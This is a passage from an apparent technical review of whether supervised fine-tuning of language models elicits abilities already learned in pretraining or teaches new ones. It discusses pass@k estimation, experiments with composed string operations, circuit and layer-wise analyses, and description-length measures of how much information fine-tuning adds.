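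The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the problems, but its base model could solve over half of them with a suitable prompt. The tuned model was therefore either failing to use an ability it already had or losing credit for how it presented its answers. Training on 1,000 maths problems recovered most of that ability, so the improvement over training on LIMA's data is well described as elicitation.

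With all 7,500 problems, five of the six models score 4 to 8 points higher than they do with a prompt, and Llama 2 70B scores 24 points higher. If that figure is right, it is the experiment's best evidence for a new skill, but the researchers made fewer runs with models of this size, so it may depend on extending the curve beyond the data.

The two sets of scores also came from different test conditions. Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled with some randomness and penalised repeated tokens, which could lower arithmetic scores because the same numbers often recur. Under the same conditions, the fine-tuned models might have had a larger lead.

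However, a better prompt might have raised the base models' scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a score of 60.0% (±9.6 points) for a pretrained 8B model with sixteen examples in the prompt, although this may be a later version than the one in the fine-tuning experiment. Compared with that score, the advantage of fine-tuning could be very small. It could reflect some learning, but more consistent use of a method already learned in pretraining would explain it equally well.

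Base models since 2024 leave even less room for a gain on GSM8K. In *No Second Run* (2026), the base model 801-30B-A3B scores 92.8% before any supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with such a model would require harder problems to show a long rise in accuracy. However, a low score without examples in the prompt is easy to misread. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of Olmo 3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% with very little added information.

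### Lambert's argument for elicitation without superficiality

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for the OLMoE models, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis "wrong" in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post on his site Interconnects. But he accepts much of what its supporters believe, arguing that post-training works by extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour already in the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues group him with Raghavendra and colleagues as critics who find the hypothesis incomplete.

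Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more from that work than from a new chassis. Lambert thinks post-training can likewise improve a model greatly while still depending on what pretraining provided. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but says these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks.

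He also doubts that style and ability are as separate as the hypothesis suggests. When a base model learns through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning, its style of answering changes, but it also scores higher on reasoning tests. Even if the training only elicits individual steps the base model could already perform, it has a large practical effect.

Some of Lambert's evidence concerns more than supervised fine-tuning. He reports that his team raised OLMoE Instruct's average score on its post-training evaluations from 35 to 48 without changing most of pretraining. But he counts midtraining, reinforcement learning, and the high-quality data that developers add at the end of pretraining as post-training. We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much supervised fine-tuning contributed, or whether the model learned something new in one of the other stages.

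Lambert considers the objection that very large fine-tuning sets do teach skills, using the example of OpenMathInstruct 2, a study in which performance improved with up to 14.3 million training examples. He replies that most of the gain came early, as one would expect if fine-tuning were mainly eliciting an existing ability. However, a power law also rises fastest at the start. On the curve for Llama 3 8B, the first 100 maths problems bring accuracy to 35.5%, and the next 7,400 add another 27 points. Elicitation explains the fast early gain well, but the long rise afterwards could come from the model using old skills more reliably or gradually learning new ones.

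Lambert thinks the strongest case for elicitation comes from reinforcement learning. He says that on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can far surpass supervised training on millions of examples. This would suggest that the supervised examples had left much of the base model's ability unused. But Lambert doesn't compare the two methods on the same base model, and the number of prompts understates the amount of training, since in reinforcement learning the model can attempt each problem many times.

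Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, citing Raghavendra and colleagues. But he says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and he considers it safer to assume that it appeared in the model's pretraining data. His textbook similarly presents elicitation as the main intuition behind post-training, according to its publisher, Manning.

For a developer, this is a sensible working assumption, because drawing out an existing ability usually takes fewer resources than teaching a new one. It can't settle the dispute, though, because it means attributing every gain to pretraining unless someone shows that the base model lacked the skill. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't show this for the problems their models learned to solve, and the scores with a prompt suggest that the base models already had the skill for many of them.

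## The case that it depends on what the base model can already do

According to the third view, no one can tell whether fine-tuning teaches a new skill without first measuring what the base model can do on the task. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts only needs to solve it more often. Another model may manage every step but never combine them, and a third may be unable to do one of the steps.

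*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning and tests it on models with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies a similar argument to supervised fine-tuning itself.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers often measure what a model can do by sampling many answers to the same problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

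$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Take a model that solves a certain problem 1% of the time. It looks incapable on one attempt and capable on 256.

| Attempts ($k$) | 1 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one correct answer | 1% | 9.6% | 47.4% | 92.4% |

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

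$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives ten answers and one is right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them miss the correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the first formula would give 41%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@$k$ on average. Qu uses the unbiased estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for programming problems.

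Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark, which can distinguish models that have the same single-attempt score. Suppose two models each score 1%. The first might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, which would give it a pass@256 of 92.4%. The second might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, so its pass@256 would still be 1%. Fine-tuning could greatly improve the first model just by making its rare successes common.

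Success after many attempts is easier to interpret than failure, because no finite number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all of its first 64 attempts more than half the time. Even after 256 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that a model's chance is below about 1.2%. A different prompt or sampling setting might also have worked.

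Success can also be misleading, because the model may have guessed. If a problem has a hundred equally likely answers, a model that picks one at random has the same pass@k as the model in the table. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Qu therefore recommends reading a random sample of the successful solutions and reporting how many reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

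Guessing is a bigger problem for facts than for long solutions. A model that kept naming towns would eventually give "Tartu" as the obscure chemist's birthplace without having learned it. It is much less likely to produce a correct thirty-line proof by luck.

### Whole solutions and single steps

Qu measures a base model in two ways. The first is full-solution support, or how readily the model produces complete correct solutions, estimated by pass@k at the largest feasible number of attempts.

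The second measure, atomic primitive coverage, concerns the component steps. The researcher breaks a correct solution into steps and tests each one separately. The prompt supplies the intermediate result and says what to do next, so the model doesn't have to plan. If $q_j$ is the model's accuracy on step $j$, its coverage of problem $x$ is

$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

In the baker's problem, the baker has four trays of twelve rolls and sells thirty, leaving 18. The steps are $4 \times 12$ and $48 - 30$. A model that gets the multiplication right 99% of the time and the subtraction right 90% of the time has a coverage of 90%. Qu takes the minimum because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution.

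The two measures define three cases.

| Case | Complete solutions | Separate steps | What further training has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model sometimes produces them | Reliable | Make existing successes more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Reliable | Teach the model to choose and connect the steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one unreliable | Supply or strengthen the missing step first |

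In the first case, training should raise pass@1 a lot but pass@k at large $k$ only a little, because the base model would already find most of the solutions in that many attempts. If pass@k at large $k$ also rises sharply, and the base model could already do the individual steps, Qu counts this as evidence that the model has learned to combine them.

A model might also appear to solve problems even though it can't do the steps they require. Qu treats this as a sign of faulty measurement. The model may have used another method or memorised the answer, or the tests of the steps may have been badly designed.

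To find out where a model gets stuck, a researcher can write the first few steps of a correct solution into the prompt and let the model finish. If the model usually fails a problem about a baker on its own but succeeds when given the first step, "4 × 12 = 48", it probably has trouble starting or organising the solution. The gain in accuracy measures how large that difficulty is.

### An experiment with two string operations

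Qu tested the framework on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. A program checked every intermediate string, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

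The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Qu fine-tuned one version of each on F alone and another on F and G separately. Copies of both versions then received composition supervision, meaning further supervised training on 100 or 300 examples that mixed F and G. Finally, every version went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions.

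The table shows accuracy on 150 unseen problems before and after reinforcement learning. Qu sampled 64 answers to each problem, so the accuracy figures from before reinforcement learning come from 9,600 attempts.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
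| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The figures before reinforcement learning are the most relevant to supervised fine-tuning. The same 300 mixed examples brought Qwen3-1.7B to 75.1% if it had already learned both operations, but only to 0.3% if it had learned F alone. The other two models show the same contrast. This directly supports the third view, since the effect of the same examples depended on what the model had already learned.

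The versions trained on F and G separately had near-perfect accuracy on each, but none solved a single test problem before seeing mixed examples. Reinforcement learning didn't change this for the two Qwen models, because they produced no correct solutions to reward. Fine-tuning on a hundred mixed examples was enough to produce some correct solutions, and reinforcement learning then made them much more common. Supervised fine-tuning had given these models a combined skill that had not appeared in 9,600 earlier attempts.

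It is less clear whether the individual operations were new to the models. Models trained only on F scored 0% on G, and models trained on both scored 100%. But even a small pretrained model can probably add three to a digit when asked plainly. The 0% score suggests that the prompts named G without explaining it. If so, training taught the models what G meant rather than how to add.

Gemma shows why failed attempts can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The version trained on F and G separately solved none of the test problems in 9,600 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 47.6%. Qu checked the training logs and found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

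The measure of separate steps did less well. After F-only training and 300 mixed examples, the models still scored almost zero when tested on G alone, even though they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing the steps separately improves on predictions from full-solution support alone. There is also no principled threshold on either measure for deciding which case a model belongs to. Real mathematical problems would be harder to classify, because they often have several valid solutions with different steps.

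### Eliciting and creating a capability

Li and Liu separate the training method from its effect on the model, two things that researchers often conflate. They define accessible support as the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while creation changes the set so that the model can produce something it practically couldn't before.

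They describe elicitation with a formula from physics. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability after training. Training assigns each answer an energy $E(x, y)$, which is low for the answers it favours. The new distribution $q$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(x,y)] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left[q(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

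The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. The solution is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it can make a rare answer common but can't do anything with an answer whose probability is zero.

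The effect can still be large. Suppose a base model uses a correct method 1% of the time and a wrong one 99% of the time. If training lowers the energy of the correct method by $4.6\beta$ relative to the wrong one, the two become equally likely. Lowering it by $9.2\beta$ reverses the original odds, so accuracy would rise from 1% to 99% even though the model had only become more likely to use a method it already had. For this reason, Li and Liu don't accept a large benchmark gain as evidence of creation.

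Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if the energy is

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the answers in the training examples. Li and Liu found this energy by working backwards from a model that reproduces the examples perfectly. It breaks down when the examples contain an answer that the base model gives with probability zero, which they take as the theoretical boundary between elicitation and creation.

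However, a language model almost never assigns an output a probability of exactly zero, so under the formula alone, nearly every change would count as elicitation. Li and Liu therefore define accessible support in terms of practical limits. For example, if a solution has twenty steps and the model has an even chance of going wrong at each, the solution's probability is less than one in a million. It is possible in principle, but ordinary sampling would almost never find it.

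Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen what a model already does or teach it something new, because its loss does not depend on where the answers came from. If developers train a model on polite, well-organised replies of a kind it can already write, they stabilise an existing behaviour. They can use the same loss on solutions that a stronger model wrote, or that someone found through a long search and checked with software, and these may contain something the model would practically never have produced. LIMA's chat answers are probably of a kind the model could already write. The reasoning traces for Olmo 3 7B Think, many of which came from stronger models, could be of either kind.

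The same distinction affects comparisons with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on a small set of human answers, it may be because reinforcement learning had access to more candidate solutions. Li and Liu say that a fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on solutions that a reward or a checker had selected.

Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. It also gives no standard way to estimate accessible support, and whether a skill counts as accessible depends on how many attempts the budget allows. Making the model with a 1% chance of success reliable would count as creation with a budget of one attempt and as elicitation with a budget of 256. A claim that fine-tuning created a skill is therefore incomplete without an account of how hard someone tried to find that skill in the base model.

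### Examples that fine-tuning fails to teach

If the third view is right, fine-tuning should sometimes fail even on its own training examples, because the base model lacks something the examples require. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models. They fine-tuned on ten data sets until the loss stopped improving, then tested the models on the same examples. On average, the models had failed to learn 15.3% of them.

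To score free-text answers consistently, they turned each training example into a multiple-choice question with the original answer as the correct option. They ran the model five times on each question and called an example unlearned if the model chose correctly in less than 20% of the runs, meaning none of the five. This test could miss some failures, because a model guessing among four options has about a 75% chance of choosing correctly at least once in five runs. It could also count learned examples as unlearned, because the models had learned to write the answers, not to pick them from a list.

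The researchers selected the 1,000 most severe cases for closer study and reported five causes.

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The base model lacked prerequisite knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later training examples overwrote earlier ones | 17.4% |
| The model had too little training on rare or complex patterns | 14.6% |
| Training examples contradicted one another | 14.1% |
| The example contradicted what the base model had learned | 13.2% |

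Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure, but only by a small margin. Together with conflicts between the example and earlier learning, it accounts for about 32% of the failures. Another 46% came from the fine-tuning data or procedure, and the five causes leave 22% unexplained. The failures therefore depended on both what the base model knew and features of the training run, such as the order of the examples.

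The category of missing knowledge is also rather broad. Xue and colleagues counted the base model as having the relevant knowledge only if its accuracy was above 80%, so a model that answered a question correctly seven times in ten would have counted as lacking it.

They also tried to supply the missing knowledge. They collected about twenty background documents for each unknown entity, mixed these with general text, and continued pretraining the base model on the mixture before fine-tuning it again. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the share of these gaps that the model filled rose from 65.3% to 82.1%. Extending the original fine-tuning from two passes over the data to ten raised it only to 66.8%. Results on legal, technical and financial questions were similar.

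Repeating the examples did little for the gaps that remained, but background reading helped. The documents contained information that the examples lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that plain documents work better than prompts and answers with the same content. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning can't add knowledge, since the models had learned about two-thirds of this material after two passes.

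When Xue and colleagues used similar continued pretraining to repair OLMo2 7B, its results fell on all six general benchmarks they report, by 1.2% on a reasoning test and by 8.1% on a multilingual version of MMLU. They suggest the model was still adjusting to the new material. These figures are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the repairs improve results on standard benchmarks.

Because OLMo2's pretraining data are open, Xue and colleagues could also search them for the content of 35,000 fine-tuning examples. They had a GPT model compare the examples with the closest passages, and found no matching knowledge for 19.3% of the examples and for 27.4% of those on professional subjects. The true shares may be lower, since the search could have missed passages among trillions of tokens. Even so, fine-tuning data evidently mix familiar and unfamiliar material, so a single answer about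 what fine-tuning teaches would average over both.

### What changes inside the network

Some researchers look inside a model for the parts that perform a task and check whether they existed before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues did this with small models whose abilities they could control, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They built a program for counting a particular letter directly into the weights of some models, and trained others to count symbols in strings generated by an artificial grammar.

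In one experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that counted one letter and fine-tuned it to count a different one. In some of the training data the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could go on counting the old letter and add the difference. They call a small change like this, on top of an existing capability, a wrapper. They found that removing a few weights or neurons could often restore the original behaviour. When a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost an ability, a little further training on the original kind of data brought it back.

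They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities. But this finding applies when the model already has a capability relevant to the new task, the condition that supporters of the third view emphasise. The models were also far simpler than a working assistant, although the researchers found supporting evidence in language models trained on short children's stories.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested how well LLaMA 7B keeps track of objects. They told the model which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. The base model was right 66% of the time. A version fine-tuned on conversations scored 67%, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, even though their fine-tuning had nothing to do with boxes.

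In the base model, the researchers found a circuit, a group of components that together perform the task. It consisted of 72 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. With the other heads disabled, the circuit matched the base model's score of 66%. The same 72 heads scored 72% and 73% in the two arithmetic models, or 88% and 89% of the full models' scores.

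Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improved a mechanism that already existed. They also found that copying internal signals from the tuned models into the base model improved its performance, which supports this conclusion. However, the percentages make the old circuit look more important to the improvement than it was. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the arithmetic models, but the original heads, working alone, account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When the researchers searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original circuit, so fine-tuning had strengthened the old heads and brought many others into the circuit.

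*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) emphasises the new parts more. It describes fine-tuning as reorganising the connections between components into a new circuit, with most of the added and deleted connections in the middle layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of the next word. If fine-tuning changed only style, one might expect changes to the last layers to be enough.

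*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their internal states were nearly the same through most of the network and diverged near the end. In OLMo2 32B, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most in the last layers.

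But the layers that changed most were not the most useful ones to train. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 7B with LoRA on the GSM8K maths problems, adding weights to only one fifth of the layers at a time. Training the layers just above the middle gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% when they spread about the same number of added weights over all layers. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. They suggest that the middle layers combine new information with old, while changes in the last layers tend to overwrite what was there.

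Their evidence for that explanation is thin. They swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions of OLMo2 13B, and the MMLU score changed by 0.001 to 0.003, or at most three questions in a thousand. Middle layers may also tolerate such swaps for unrelated reasons. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that middle layers are generally resilient to deletion and swapping. The maths scores are also puzzling, because the 32B model reached only 29% with all layers trained, almost the same as the 7B model. The experiment probably left much of the larger model's ability unused.

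Other studies have similar results for the last layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) also reports the largest changes there, but changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better performance. In *DiaBlo* (2025), Llama 3 8B scored 31.6% on GSM8K when only its last eight layers were trained, 58.9% with only the second group of eight and 60.7% with only the first. The early layers were at least as useful as the middle ones in this test, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues found in OLMo2.

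These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning for mathematics only adjusts the choice of words at the end of the network. They don't show whether the model had the skill before fine-tuning, because a change in the early layers could either build a new procedure or make an existing one easier to use. Even the best result in *DiaBlo* is only about six points above the 54.7% that the same base model scored with solved examples in its prompt.

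## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

Researchers can also measure how much information they have to add to a base model before it does a task well. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the model must already have held nearly everything the task requires, but if it takes gigabytes, fine-tuning could have supplied much of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define this quantity so that a training set, a LoRA adapter and a prompt can all be measured in bits.

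### The shortest program that does the task

Their definition starts with a task $T$, which consists of a distribution $p$ of inputs and a function $S$ that scores the answers. In GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program $P$ reads an input $x$ and returns an answer, and its score on the task is the average over all inputs:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[S(x, P(x))\right]$$

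The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

To solve 90% of grade-school maths problems without help, a program would have to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it could call on a language model. The conditional complexity therefore gives the program free access to a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length:

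$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Suppose, for example, that the shortest program is ten billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it. The model then supplies all but 5,000 of those bits.

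In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one, even at a high target score. This version can be tested without deciding what counts as "knowledge" or a "capability".

The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and shares its drawback that no general method can find the shortest program. Researchers can only write programs that work and treat the length of each one as an upper bound. The complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, since it would mean finding the shortest maths solver that uses no pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't attempt this. They assumed that their tasks were complex and measured only the complexity given the model, so they never measured $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ itself.

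### Turning data, weights and prompts into programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any file it loads, and its length is their combined size in bits. Software libraries, including those that run language models, don't count toward the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built these programs in three ways.

For the first kind, they put compressed training examples in the file. The program decompresses the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses the model's own predictions, so a token that the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is the token's fine-tuning loss in different units. The researchers compressed each batch just before training on it, so later examples take up less space as the model learns to predict them. The program repeats the same updates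 in the same order, so it can always decode the next batch.

A program can instead contain trained LoRA weights, which it adds to the model before answering the questions. Each weight takes 16 bits to store. The researchers also used a variant, Bayesian-LoRA, that learns how many weights it needs and how precisely to store them.

The remaining programs don't change the weights. Each contains a compressed prompt with a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, much like the fixed prompt that Lin and colleagues wrote.

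The length of the finished program measures how much information a task needs, but indicates little about how much data or computing a developer would need to find that information. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their maths adapters on up to 395,000 examples, but counted only the adapter and its script in the length.

They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and the checkable instructions of IFEval. In most experiments they used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before the developers added instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining. The added data therefore can't explain the results from these checkpoints, though they might have explained results from the finished base models.

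### What 545 bytes can do

The researchers recorded the best score they found at each program length. Prompts scored highest among the shortest programs, small training sets among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

| Model and task | Score before | Program length | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, maths (GSM8K) | below 30% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, maths (GSM8K) | below 30% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
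| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 |

The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Instruction following took more information, and the models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Most of the 4,358 bits are Python code. The script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 for the compressed prompt. The script that trains on a small set of examples takes up 2,832, which leaves 1,526 for the compressed examples. Both remainders are under 200 bytes, which seems too little to teach a model to solve multi-step word problems.

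A model may need so little because it can already do the task and only has to learn which task the user wants. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?" The reply could reasonably be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example may be enough to show which kind of reply to give, and the model can then answer thousands of other questions the same way. The improvement can be far larger than the information in the example, because the example only has to pick out one of the model's existing abilities.

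The jump from below 30% to 72.2% is also partly due to a weak baseline, which used a minimal prompt without solved examples. Much of the gain is therefore the difference between a poor prompt and a good one, as expected under the elicitation view.

### Does this answer the finding that accuracy keeps growing?

Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with more training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use the target score in the definition to reply to this finding. The hypothesis now requires only that a short program reach a high score, not the highest possible score.

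The new definition answers the objection mainly by dropping the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance, which brings the hypothesis closer to what Zhou and colleagues originally wrote. But the new results confirm the critics' observation. Olmo 3 32B needed about 275 times as much information to go from 72.2% to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the remaining improvement may require considerably more information.

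The revised claim is also difficult to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, because they see no principled way to choose one. If a critic found that a task required a long program, a supporter could answer that the target score was too high. And because the claim concerns "many" tasks, one exception would not refute it.

The definition is more useful for plotting results than as a yes-or-no test. Two researchers can agree that a model reaches 72.2% with 545 bytes and still disagree about whether that makes fine-tuning superficial. They would also need other evidence to tell whether the last few points come from new skills or from more reliable use of old ones, because the byte count doesn't distinguish between the two.

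### A different line, drawn at the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* classifies changes by where they happen in the network rather than by how much information they contain. It counts as superficial only what retraining the output layer can achieve. The method runs a base model and the developer's tuned version on the same text, then adjusts the base model's output layer until its next-token probabilities are as close as possible to the tuned model's. Any advantage the tuned model still has over the adjusted base model counts as deep.

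On harmful requests, the new output layer removed every answer with the worst harmfulness rating from both Llama 2 models, just as the developer's tuning had. On GSM8K, it recovered only part of the improvement from that tuning. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

| Base model | Base score | With a retrained output layer | Developer's tuned version | Share of the gain recovered |
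|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

One problem is to find the total cost of three orders of pastries. The base model added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it worked through the orders one at a time and correctly found that they cost \$204, \$160 and \$330, but then gave the total as \$894 instead of \$694. The tuned model added them correctly. The paper takes errors like this as a sign that calculation requires changes deeper in the network.

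However, the part that the output layer couldn't recover may still have been in the base model. Llama 2 13B scored 22.6% with its new output layer but 28.1% when Zhang and colleagues put solved examples in its prompt, without changing any weights. Mistral 7B scored 43.1% with such a prompt, almost as much as the tuned version in the table, although the two studies may have used different releases of the model. Better prompting therefore recovered much of what the output-layer method would count as deep knowledge.

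This supports Vergara-Browne and colleagues' objection to the output-layer definition. The method also can't keep the added information small, because an output layer is large. In Llama 2 7B, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million weights, which take up 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. A change confined to the last step can therefore be very large in bits, while a prompt of a hundred bytes can affect every layer. Because the two definitions measure different things, a study may find fine-tuning "superficial" by one but not by the other.

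### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their method to models at different stages of training. No program they tried scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, while the best scored 67.6% with the pretrained model. This is indirect evidence that the task is complex, since none of the training data or adapters could make up for the missing pretraining. The result for IFEval is less clear, because the random model reached 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%. Some IFEval instructions, such as avoiding commas, are probably easy to satisfy with meaningless text.

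The pretrained models sometimes needed very long programs to reach their best scores. SmolLM3's accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only at about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits (6.2 gigabytes), ten thousand times more than the roughly $5 \times 10^6$ bits at which Olmo 3 7B levelled off. Taken literally, SmolLM3's figure would mean that getting the most out of its pretraining requires adding a vast amount of information.

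The upper bound is almost certainly far too high. SmolLM3 has about three billion weights, which take up $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits at 16 bits each, so the winning program evidently stored a complete new copy of the model. But the whole maths training set takes up only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. A program could include the compressed data, repeat the same training run and arrive at the same weights, which would lower the upper bound by a factor of more than a thousand. The current bound reflects the size of the program the researchers happened to find, and the task itself may need far less information.

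After post-training, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about $10^4$ bits made little difference to the scores of either SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training draws out what the model learned in pretraining. In a summary for general readers, they say their results support the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information".

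The experiment can't show this, because the measure doesn't count the information in a model's weights at any stage of training. If post-training had taught SmolLM3 an entirely new skill, the weights would contain it and a short program would be enough to use it. The same would be true if post-training had only made an old skill easier to use. The rise to 82.8% suggests that training added something, since no program got the pretrained model above 58.4%. But supervised fine-tuning may not have been the source, because SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the first pretraining stage and post-training.

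Both developers also included GSM8K training data, or questions derived from it, in post-training. A model that has already practised a task should need little further help with it. The researchers acknowledge this and added two other tasks to separate the explanations, but the overlap remains for GSM8K.

### Arbitrary facts

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose a developer wants a model to know 8,000 facts about invented people, and each question has about a million equally likely answers. Choosing one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the whole set takes

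$$8{,}000 \times 20 = 160{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

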